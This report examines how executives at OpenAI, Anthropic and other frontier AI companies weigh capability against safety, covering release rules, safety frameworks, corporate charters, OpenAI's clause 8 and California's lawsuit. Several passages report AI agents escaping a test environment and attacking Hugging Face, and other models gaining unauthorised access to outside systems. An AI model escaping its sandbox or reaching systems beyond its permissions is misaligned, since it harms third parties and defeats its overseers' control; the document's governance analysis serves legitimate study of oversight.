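# How AI company executives choose between capability and safety when neither has agreed priority

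## What are the two mandates, and what would ranking them mean?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models. Their executives have two mandates that can conflict. The capability mandate is to build more capable models and release them on schedule. The safety mandate is to prevent serious harm from a model in training, internal use or release. The threshold for serious harm is high. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy document from May 2026, covers risks such as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

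Anthropic pursued both capability and safety in the autumn of 2026. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, it told investors that new models drive usage, which drives revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. It launched two such models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to its *Announcements*. Three weeks later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

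The safety mandate comes with deadlines too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it finished on 6 October.

### Where the mandates meet

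A model goes through training, internal use, testing, release and later updates, and these stages overlap a good deal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared companies' frontier safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists tests during training, before deployment and after it. A frontier safety framework is a published document in which a company links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require and names who decides.

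During training, safety work mostly means isolating the model and monitoring what it does. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) collected figures that OpenAI released in August 2026. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Stricter security took substantial engineering work and delayed research. The company also stopped reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In September, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology outlet's summary of an OpenAI post. All these figures come from OpenAI, and the 20% covers only the activity it monitors, so it is a poor measure of the resources the company puts into safety overall.

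Internal use begins when employees put an unreleased model to work. They may connect it to the company's code, chat system and infrastructure, which makes the model more useful and its mistakes more damaging. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared an accident at this stage to a plane on a test flight falling on people who had never boarded it. A company can reduce the risk by restricting what the model can reach, but this also slows the researchers who would like to use it to build the next one.

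Testing takes people and calendar time. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, from 29 countries. According to OpenAI's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, they had access for several months. They worked on snapshots of the model while training and safety work continued, so testing did not necessarily delay the launch by that long. How much a test delays a release depends a lot on whether it can run alongside other work. By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company had also begun to host assessors from four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

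The cost of delay is easiest to see at release, because a finished model earns nothing until it launches. Many companies have a launch gate, where a named person or body must approve a release before it can proceed. The approver has to judge the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI has acknowledged that asking for stronger evidence of safety slows its releases, according to IT之家. Anthropic acknowledged the opposite worry in its prospectus, that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported. When a model launches, the company usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model's tests, known risks and safeguards.

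Further training or a new connection to other software can change what a released model is able to do. For models under EU law, OpenAI commits to reassess when such a change seriously undermines its earlier case for accepting the risk. It also commits to decide every six months whether its report on each of its most capable models needs revising, but it does not consider a revision necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A fast release schedule can therefore reduce the paperwork on the old model, though the new one needs its own assessment.

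Decisions made before launch day settle most of the trade-off between safety and capability, though launch day gets most of the attention. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

### Why the conflict is only partial

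Some safety work also improves the product, which complicates the choice between safety and capability. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes progress on alignment (getting a model to try to do the right thing by human standards) as "very intertwined" with general AI progress. His best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. This method began as alignment research and became key to making the early AI assistants. A model that follows instructions is safer, and it is also what customers pay for.

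In another of his examples, the motives are harder to separate. OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's written reasoning from users to avoid pressure to train that reasoning to look good, since such training would have made it less useful for catching bad behaviour. Hiding it also made the model harder for competitors to copy, which Pachocki calls a secondary reason. Outsiders can't easily check which reason weighed more, and people inside the company don't have to work it out when the same action serves both mandates.

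Capability can also help safety. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that the world will need them for defence against other AI systems, though he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. He also expects AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring, which would make safety research a condition of further capability. Although he is responsible for both mandates and has an obvious interest in finding them compatible, he wants limits on scaling when there isn't enough confidence in safety.

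The two mandates still conflict over work that does little or nothing for the product, such as waiting, running monitors, or repeating a test that found no problem last time. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear and that it has to divide limited funds between computing power, talent and safety. It has separately said that safety took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July 2026, a figure Wang and Soni also report. That figure is hard to interpret because some of the other 94% may have made models safer, and some of the 6% may have made them sell better.

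### Who holds both

A dual-mandate executive is one person who answers for both capability and safety. The chief executive is the obvious example. Amodei answers for Anthropic's launch on 9 November and its pause on 30 November.

Research heads often hold both mandates too, since they oversee the models and have a say in how to test them. Mark Chen was OpenAI's chief research officer in July 2026. That month, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* covered a reshuffle that put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title, vice president of research and safety, includes both mandates.

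Pachocki's counterpart at Anthropic is Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist. *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (Expansión, November 2026), a profile of the company's founders, listed his responsibilities as technical research, model evaluation and reducing risks from advanced systems. He therefore helps both to build the models and to evaluate them.

### Ways to settle a conflict

A priority rule determines in advance which mandate prevails when the two conflict. The strictest version is a lexical ordering, in which the second mandate matters only when the options tie on the first. If safety ranks first, an executive choosing between release dates compares them on risk alone and considers commercial value only when the risks are equal.

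A threshold rule excludes every option above a set level of risk and allows a choice among the rest. Older industries express such levels as probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, treating what a model can do as a proxy for how much harm it might cause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, bars deployment of a model with "High" capability until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks, but someone still has to decide what counts as sufficient.

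In a weighted trade-off, the executive measures both goals on one scale and picks the option with the highest total. Cost-benefit analysis is the familiar form. Ziosi and colleagues consider it poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty, especially where the harm is hard to quantify or falls on the public, and they list choosing a better method as an open problem.

Other arrangements don't rank the goals. A fixed budget share reserves a percentage of staff or computing power for safety, whatever the schedule. Anthropic's 6% was measured over one week and is not a commitment. A veto lets a named person or body stop a release without having to persuade the others. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to rocket launches, where each station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads Anthropic's framework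 of February 2026 as giving veto points on big capability advances to the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Two of the four are dual-mandate executives, so whether they use their vetoes depends on how they themselves rank the mandates.

Finally, leaders can decide case by case. The same Anthropic framework moved the company in this direction by replacing a binary trigger for stopping training with more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

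### One model, three release dates

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of rule matters. A company can ship a finished model now, in two weeks or in eight weeks. Waiting lets it improve the safeguards but loses customers. "Value" ($V$) is what the launch is worth to the company, in arbitrary units, and the chance of severe harm ($p$) is the risk that remains after safeguards. The last three columns give the weighted score, $V - pH$, where $H$ is the weight that someone has given to severe harm.

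| Option | Value | Chance of severe harm | Score at H = 2,000 | Score at H = 10,000 | Score at H = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship now | 100 | 0.4% | 92 | 60 | −100 |
| Delay two weeks | 90 | 0.2% | 86 | 70 | −10 |
| Delay eight weeks | 60 | 0.1% | 58 | 50 | 10 |

An executive who puts safety first in a lexical ordering waits eight weeks. One who puts capability first ships now. Add a fourth option, never releasing the model, with a value of 0 and a risk of 0%, and the safety-first executive has to take it every time. (Unless withholding a model carries risks of its own, as Pachocki's argument about defence would suggest.)

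A threshold of 0.25% rules out shipping now but allows a delay of either two or eight weeks, and the two-week delay is worth more. If the threshold were 0.15%, only the eight-week delay would meet it, while at 0.5% the company could ship today.

Under the weighted trade-off, the best choice depends on $H$. Shipping now beats the two-week delay when $100 - 0.004H > 90 - 0.002H$, or when $H$ is below 5,000. The two-week delay beats the eight-week delay when $90 - 0.002H > 60 - 0.001H$, or when $H$ is below 30,000. Above 30,000, the eight-week delay is best. If 100 units stand for $1 billion, even a two-week delay is worthwhile only if severe harm costs more than $50 billion, fifty times the damage figure in OpenAI's definition. An executive's estimate of that cost could easily be lower than $50 billion if it counts only the company's own losses, but could be far higher if it includes the losses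 of strangers.

A fixed budget share doesn't determine the date, though it might change the figures in the table if a larger safety team could do eight weeks of work in four. A veto rules out whatever its holder won't accept, so a veto by someone who refuses anything above 0.25% has the same result as the threshold.

Without a rule, the outcome depends partly on the default. If the launch date stands unless somebody proves the model dangerous, a model with a disputed 0.4% figure probably ships. If the model waits until somebody shows that it is safe enough, the same evidence holds it back. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes leaned towards caution by treating a model as over a capability threshold because it could not rule that out.

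Under most of the rules, the decision also depends on who estimates the risk. Suppose a more optimistic team puts the risk of shipping now at 0.24% instead of 0.4%. The risk is then below the 0.25% threshold, so the model ships even though the rule hasn't changed. Halving all three estimates doubles the break-even prices in the weighted trade-off, to 10,000 and 60,000. The lexical ordering is less sensitive to the estimates because it uses only the order of the risks, not their size.

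An estimator can also change the baseline. Many AI companies now assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some reference point. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use different reference points, including their own previous models and their competitors'. If a rival's model already carries a 0.3% chance of severe harm, our invented company could describe shipping now as adding 0.1%, well under its threshold. The rival could then describe its next model the same way, using our company's model as the baseline.

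## Which comes first under the law, company charters and safety frameworks?

Company law doesn't put either mandate first. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated social purpose. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Delaware law requires the company to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. That benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

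Directors have to weigh the three interests against each other, but the law doesn't rank them or set their weights. In the earlier example with three release dates, a board could ship now or wait eight weeks, and either decision could count as balancing the interests. The stated benefit doesn't help much, because "responsible" supports the safety mandate and "development" supports the capability mandate.

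Courts are unlikely to decide whether capability or safety comes first. Delaware's statute protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty to balance (in a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough), so someone who owns no shares can't use the statute to challenge the release of a model they think is dangerous.

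Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta are ordinary corporations. Their charters give directors no public benefit to weigh against shareholders' returns, though courts give directors a lot of room to judge what will pay off in the long run. Either board could delay a model because an accident would drive away customers or bring lawsuits. The delay would be harder to defend in court if the board admitted that it would cost shareholders money even in the long run and was meant only to protect other people. Promises outside the charter don't change this. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, from Boston 25 News, notes that the motto was never legally binding.

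The difference is clearest when somebody offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Boston 25 News that Elon Musk had offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run it. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price. Release decisions are rarely so clear-cut, because there is no offer price to show what launching two weeks early is worth. Ordinary and public benefit corporations may therefore differ less in their everyday decisions than in their charters.

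### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has added an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that helps choose its directors. The trust's five trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presented the trust as the company's main innovation on the basic public benefit form.

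The Trust changes who balances stockholders' financial interests with the public benefit, but it doesn't rank one above the other. Anthropic says the Trust's purpose is to give directors the accountability and incentives to "appropriately balance" the two.

The Trust's power is also indirect. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the prospectus doesn't describe any power for the Trust to dismiss the chief executive. Trustees who objected to a launch would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule management. The launch could easily happen before that process was finished.

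The founders also keep much of the control. Anthropic's seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an aggregator's summary and so a weaker source than the filing, describes a board of seven, of whom the Trust elects three and other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, who may hold the deciding vote, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, will sit on that committee.

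The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he thinks looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This is a critic's reading, but it fits the Trust's stated job, which is to oversee the balance between profit and public benefit rather than judge individual models.

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the company's public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurts near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit. This makes caution easier to defend, because a shareholder who bought after reading the warning would have trouble complaining about a delay. The warning permits directors to wait but doesn't oblige them to.

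### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI has a priority rule for decisions about safety and security. It started as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit controls. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object, on conditions set out in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Clause 8 requires the corporation's charter to make the board consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Directors may not consider the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest" on these issues.

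In one respect this is stricter than a lexical ordering, because directors can't use profit even to break a tie.

But a director can put the mission above money without putting safety above capability, because building AGI can itself serve the mission. A director who believes that wide release makes the world safer, or that a slower OpenAI would leave the field to less careful rivals, can vote to release a model without considering shareholders. OpenAI's leaders have argued along these lines. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quoted Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Pachocki, the chief scientist, as writing that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". They may be right, but the argument often favours the same decision as the profit motive would, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a director has followed clause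 8.

OpenAI's older Charter has a rule that comes closer to putting safety first. The memorandum requires the corporation to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. This could mean giving up the capability race altogether. But the rule applies only in that rare situation, not to decisions such as whether next month's model needs two more weeks of testing.

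#### Whom clause 8 binds, and on what

The clause covers the corporation's directors and the members of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. It doesn't mention executives, research heads or other staff. Altman is both chief executive and a director, so the clause applies to him when he votes on the board. It is much less clear whether it applies when he sets a launch date as chief executive.

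The memorandum doesn't define a safety or security issue either. The closest it comes is the committee's remit, which covers safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". That surely includes a decision to release a model with dangerous hacking skills. It's less clear whether it includes a decision to give a product team computing power that a safety team wanted. If that counts as ordinary business, the directors go back to balancing competing interests, so whoever classifies the decision also determines which rule applies.

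#### What the committee can halt

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and cannot sit on the corporation's. The memorandum requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

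The memorandum expressly lets the committee halt releases. It doesn't expressly mention training runs or internal tests, although the approval right may cover them. A lot of the risk arises at those earlier stages, as the previous section described.

Delaware's attorney general issued a parallel document, the Statement of No Objection. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, but it counts 20 concessions across the two documents and regards the mission-only rule as the most important. California's memorandum can end only if both sides agree in writing, and OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

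### Has OpenAI complied?

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain published a review of OpenAI's compliance. The best evidence in OpenAI's favour was Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that he had met no pushback. The campaign found this encouraging, though it lacked details of when and why the committee had acted. Kolter was describing his own committee, so his account can't show whether it should have stepped in more often.

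Most of the campaign's criticisms concern the independence and resources of the committee, whose members are part-time directors. The campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation, although it had hired people for its grant-making. Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who wasn't also on the corporation's board. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to add a second such director, and after ten months OpenAI hadn't named one. It had appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince, whose companies are OpenAI customers, to both boards.

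The campaign also questioned whether OpenAI had followed the mission-only rule in the months before July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The campaign considered the attack foreseeable and avoidable, but didn't know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

This gap in the evidence matters a lot for clause 8, which restricts what directors may consider. A careless decision by staff doesn't show that directors considered shareholders' financial interests, and directors can't have weighed those interests on a problem they never heard about. OpenAI could therefore have an unsafe testing programme without breaching the clause. The campaign's evidence better supports a different charge, that the committee lacks the people and information to do its job, and much of that evidence is that the campaign couldn't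 find certain information in public. OpenAI could answer several of the criticisms by publishing the contract that sets out the committee's approval right, as the campaign asked.

### Who decides under the safety frameworks

Charters and agreements with regulators leave most model decisions to the companies' own frameworks. The table compares OpenAI's arrangements with Anthropic's.

| | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (April 2025), with the memorandum (October 2025) | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) |
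|---|---|---|
| Who assesses or recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report |
| Who approves | Chief executive, or someone he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who accepts residual risk | Chief executive, or someone he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else can refuse | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Trust, but only when the case relies heavily on marginal risk |

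OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The group advises the company's leadership, which can reject its recommendations. The chief executive or someone he has chosen therefore accepts the remaining risk, and the chief executive is also responsible for the launch schedule.

The Preparedness Framework was out of date by September 2026. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI hadn't revised it since before the restructuring, despite a commitment to review it at least once a year. The framework left out the committee's power under the memorandum to halt a release. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework.

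OpenAI also has the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which it wrote to comply with a California law, SB 53, and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking the framework. But according to Not For Private Gain, the framework doesn't assign the Safety Advisory Group the same responsibilities and applies largely to models that OpenAI deploys externally. The group's role therefore depends mainly on the other document, which has less legal force.

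At Anthropic, the main document for these decisions is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts assess the risks and write a draft, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans. They tell the board and the Trust afterwards.

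Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy and interprets its wording. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Kaplan, a dual-mandate executive. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report, but only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. The extra check is sensible there because the company chooses the baseline for measuring that risk. The Trust can also require an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a release.

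#### The standard each framework applies

The frameworks also differ in what the approver has to decide. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is mostly a threshold rule (see the previous section), while Anthropic's policy is mostly a weighted trade-off. Anthropic must explain in a Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks, but the policy doesn't specify how much risk a given benefit can justify.

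Anthropic does commit to a threshold rule in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research to a degree set out in the policy, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This first commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

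Outside those cases, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing, which leaves the choice to its executives. The conditions replaced a broader commitment in earlier versions of the policy. Anthropic argues that the world could end up less safe if one company stops while less careful rivals continue. That may well be true, but the conditions make the rule weakest in a close race, when executives are likely to be under the most pressure to release.

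Google DeepMind and Meta have also kept the final decision inside the company. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 assigned internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, to approve the company's response when a model nears a dangerous capability. Meta's framework from the same month let a leadership team approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Both documents are old for this field, and Google DeepMind published a new version that September, so the bodies in charge may have changed.

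### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI nonprofit and the corporation in San Francisco Superior Court. His press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has ruled on the allegations.

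The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and ...". In other words, the state alleges that OpenAI put capability first in practice. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and obstructed the state's investigation.

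The complaint cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these cases itself, and they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* pointed out. A company that looks hard for incidents will find more of them, so the number alone is a poor guide to how careless OpenAI was.

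The state makes two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and it relies partly on what OpenAI told the public about its safety measures. The second is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. If the court accepts that approach, a judge will weigh harm against social value, a trade-off that OpenAI's executives previously made themselves.

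California is seeking court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, along with any profits the company made from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size, so the orders to change its practices would probably matter more. However, a court could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure.

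Neither claim is for breach of the 2025 memorandum, and the complaint's opening paragraphs don't mention it. This is a little surprising, since Bonta's office negotiated the memorandum and any dispute under it would go to the same court. One possible reason is that a breach of clause 8 would be hard to prove. The state would need evidence of what directors had considered, whereas its nuisance claim depends on the danger to the public. The memorandum could still come up later, for example as evidence of what OpenAI had promised.

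OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the company's response since July extensive and transparent. The response included technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

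Pusateri has a point about other companies. Even Not For Private Gain, which called OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious, noted that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But neither those incidents nor later improvements settle whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate before July.

### What directors' duties leave to executives

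The public benefit duty and clause 8 both apply to directors, who see only a small part of a company's work. Executives and their staff decide which test to repeat, which alert to investigate and whether an evaluation can continue overnight. For example, Not For Private Gain reports that in June 2026 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation that later led to the Hugging Face attack, and advised that stopping it "was not required". If no director took part in that safety decision, clause 8 did not directly apply to it.

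Directors can influence such decisions by setting policies, asking questions and replacing the chief executive, but they depend on executives for much of the information they need to do this. The memorandum entitles Kolter to attend the corporation's board meetings and receive the same safety information as its board. If executives don't take a problem to the board, he won't learn of it this way. His committee can ask for more information, but it has to know what to ask about.

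Anthropic's executives have a similar influence over what their board decides. The board and the Trust vote on a Risk Report only if marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead, and the executives who make that case are well placed to judge whether it does. Staff who disagree can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports. This could expose a failure to follow the procedure, but it is less useful when the procedure was followed and the judgement was poor.

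The memorandum also requires directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards to take annual training, so that they understand their duties are to the mission and not to private interests. It does not require the executives under them, who have launch dates to meet, to take such training.

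## What do decision-makers do when two goals have no agreed order?

Decision-makers mostly avoid deciding which goal matters more. Richard Cyert and James March explained how in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (Gibbons, 2019) calls the book probably the most important contribution to the study of how organisations work internally. Cyert and March saw a company as a coalition of people who want different things. They wrote, "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not."

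March had earlier called the executive a "political broker", someone who can't just pay everyone to accept one overriding goal. Instead, people often cooperate in exchange for a commitment about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour some fields over others. An AI company executive who promises computing power to the safety team could be making the same kind of bargain. If so, we could infer little from the promise about how the executive ranks capability and safety.

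### Taking goals in turn

Cyert and March thought that companies handle conflict between goals in three main ways, which they called "quasi-resolution" because the underlying conflict never goes away. Companies divide the work, so that each department pursues its own goal and mostly ignores the others. They also accept the first option they find that reaches an acceptable level of each goal. And they deal with goals in turn, working on whichever has fallen below its target until it recovers. For example, a manufacturer under pressure to keep production steady and to satisfy customers might do first one and then the other.

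The earlier example with three release dates shows how setting an acceptable level for each goal can hide a conflict between them. Suppose the company wants a launch worth at least 80 and a risk of no more than 0.25%. The two-week delay satisfies both, so nobody has to decide which matters more. If the company raises its commercial target to 95, no date satisfies both. Managers then look for a new option, such as a faster way to improve the safeguards, or they relax one of the targets. Without a priority rule, they have no agreed way to choose which one to relax.

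Spare resources, which researchers call slack, can postpone a choice between two goals. Gaba and Joseph (2023), in *Content and process*, a review of research that builds on Cyert and March, explain that projects with different goals can coexist more easily when they compete less for resources. Successful companies usually have more slack. AI companies are unusual because they can raise enormous sums and still be short of computing power and time. Spare money doesn't help much if the safety team and the next training run need the same chips in the same week.

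Dividing the work also affects what executives hear. Cyert and March expected departments to slant their information to get the decision they wanted, and expected everyone else to allow for this. A safety team might round its risk estimate up because it expects the product team to round down. An executive who knows both habits will discount both estimates, and may also discount an honest warning.

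The evidence for taking goals in turn is fairly good. Gaba and Joseph cite studies in which companies responded to poor performance on a less important goal only when they were doing well on a more important one. However, they criticise this research for assuming that priorities are stable and uncontested. They add that taking goals in turn reduces coordination problems only if the work divides into separate parts. Releasing an AI model doesn't divide very well, because the capability and safety mandates both concern the same model and release date.

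Cyert and March's description should still fit AI companies, which have departments, targets and limited attention like any other large organisation. But it is less useful for predicting what they will do next. Anthropic's launch on 9 November 2026 and its pause three weeks later could be the result of the company taking its goals in turn, or of its executives learning something alarming in between.

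### Does a manager with two objectives have any?

The economist Michael Jensen thought it was a mistake to leave goals unranked. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, Jensen (2010) argues that it is logically impossible to maximise in more than one dimension, so purposeful behaviour needs a single objective. In the release example, maximising value and minimising risk require two different dates. An executive told to do both is also hard to hold to account, because each of the three dates is best, or at least defensible, under some weighting of the two goals.

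Jensen proposed making the company's long-run value the objective. In another version of the essay, published online in 2015, he called this "enlightened value maximization". Managers would still look after customers, employees and others, but they would settle conflicts by choosing what most increased the firm's value.

Jensen's logical argument is correct, but it only shows that somebody has to rank the options. A lexical ordering with safety first would rank them just as well as long-run value would. His case for market value depends on a second argument, that society does best when every company maximises its own value. He limited this claim to a world without monopoly or externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on outsiders. A severe AI accident would be a very large externality, so his case for choosing market value is much weaker for AI companies, though his point about accountability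 still applies to them.

Cyert and March partly answer Jensen's problem. A manager who only has to reach an acceptable level on each goal isn't maximising anything and can satisfy several goals at once. Jensen's problem still applies when no option satisfies them all.

### The case for staying vague

A different reply is that an exact ranking could drive people away. In 1984 the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that clarity is the wrong standard for judging how well an organisation communicates. He said deliberately ambiguous language promotes "unified diversity", in which people can share a commitment while interpreting it differently. In his view, it also makes change easier, because leaders can reinterpret an old goal without renouncing it.

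Anthropic's stated purpose, the "responsible development" of AI, leaves open whether capability or safety comes first. People who joined to build powerful models can support it, and so can people who joined because they feared such models. The two groups would probably struggle to agree on how much extra risk is worth taking to launch a week earlier. If the company had to settle that before hiring anyone, it might lose people it needs for both goals.

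Ambiguity also has drawbacks, and Eisenberg acknowledged that it helps preserve privileged positions. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) contrast his view with research that treats ambiguity as a persistent obstacle to working together, partly because people can't fix a problem they can't identify. Institute for PR's *Ambiguous Communication* describes Annette Markham's 1996 case study of how employees at a small design company coped with ambiguous communication from managers. Employees may not feel free to express their views to someone with authority over them, even though vague instructions are supposed to invite many viewpoints. In a company with vague goals, the chief executive's interpretation is likely to win most of the time.

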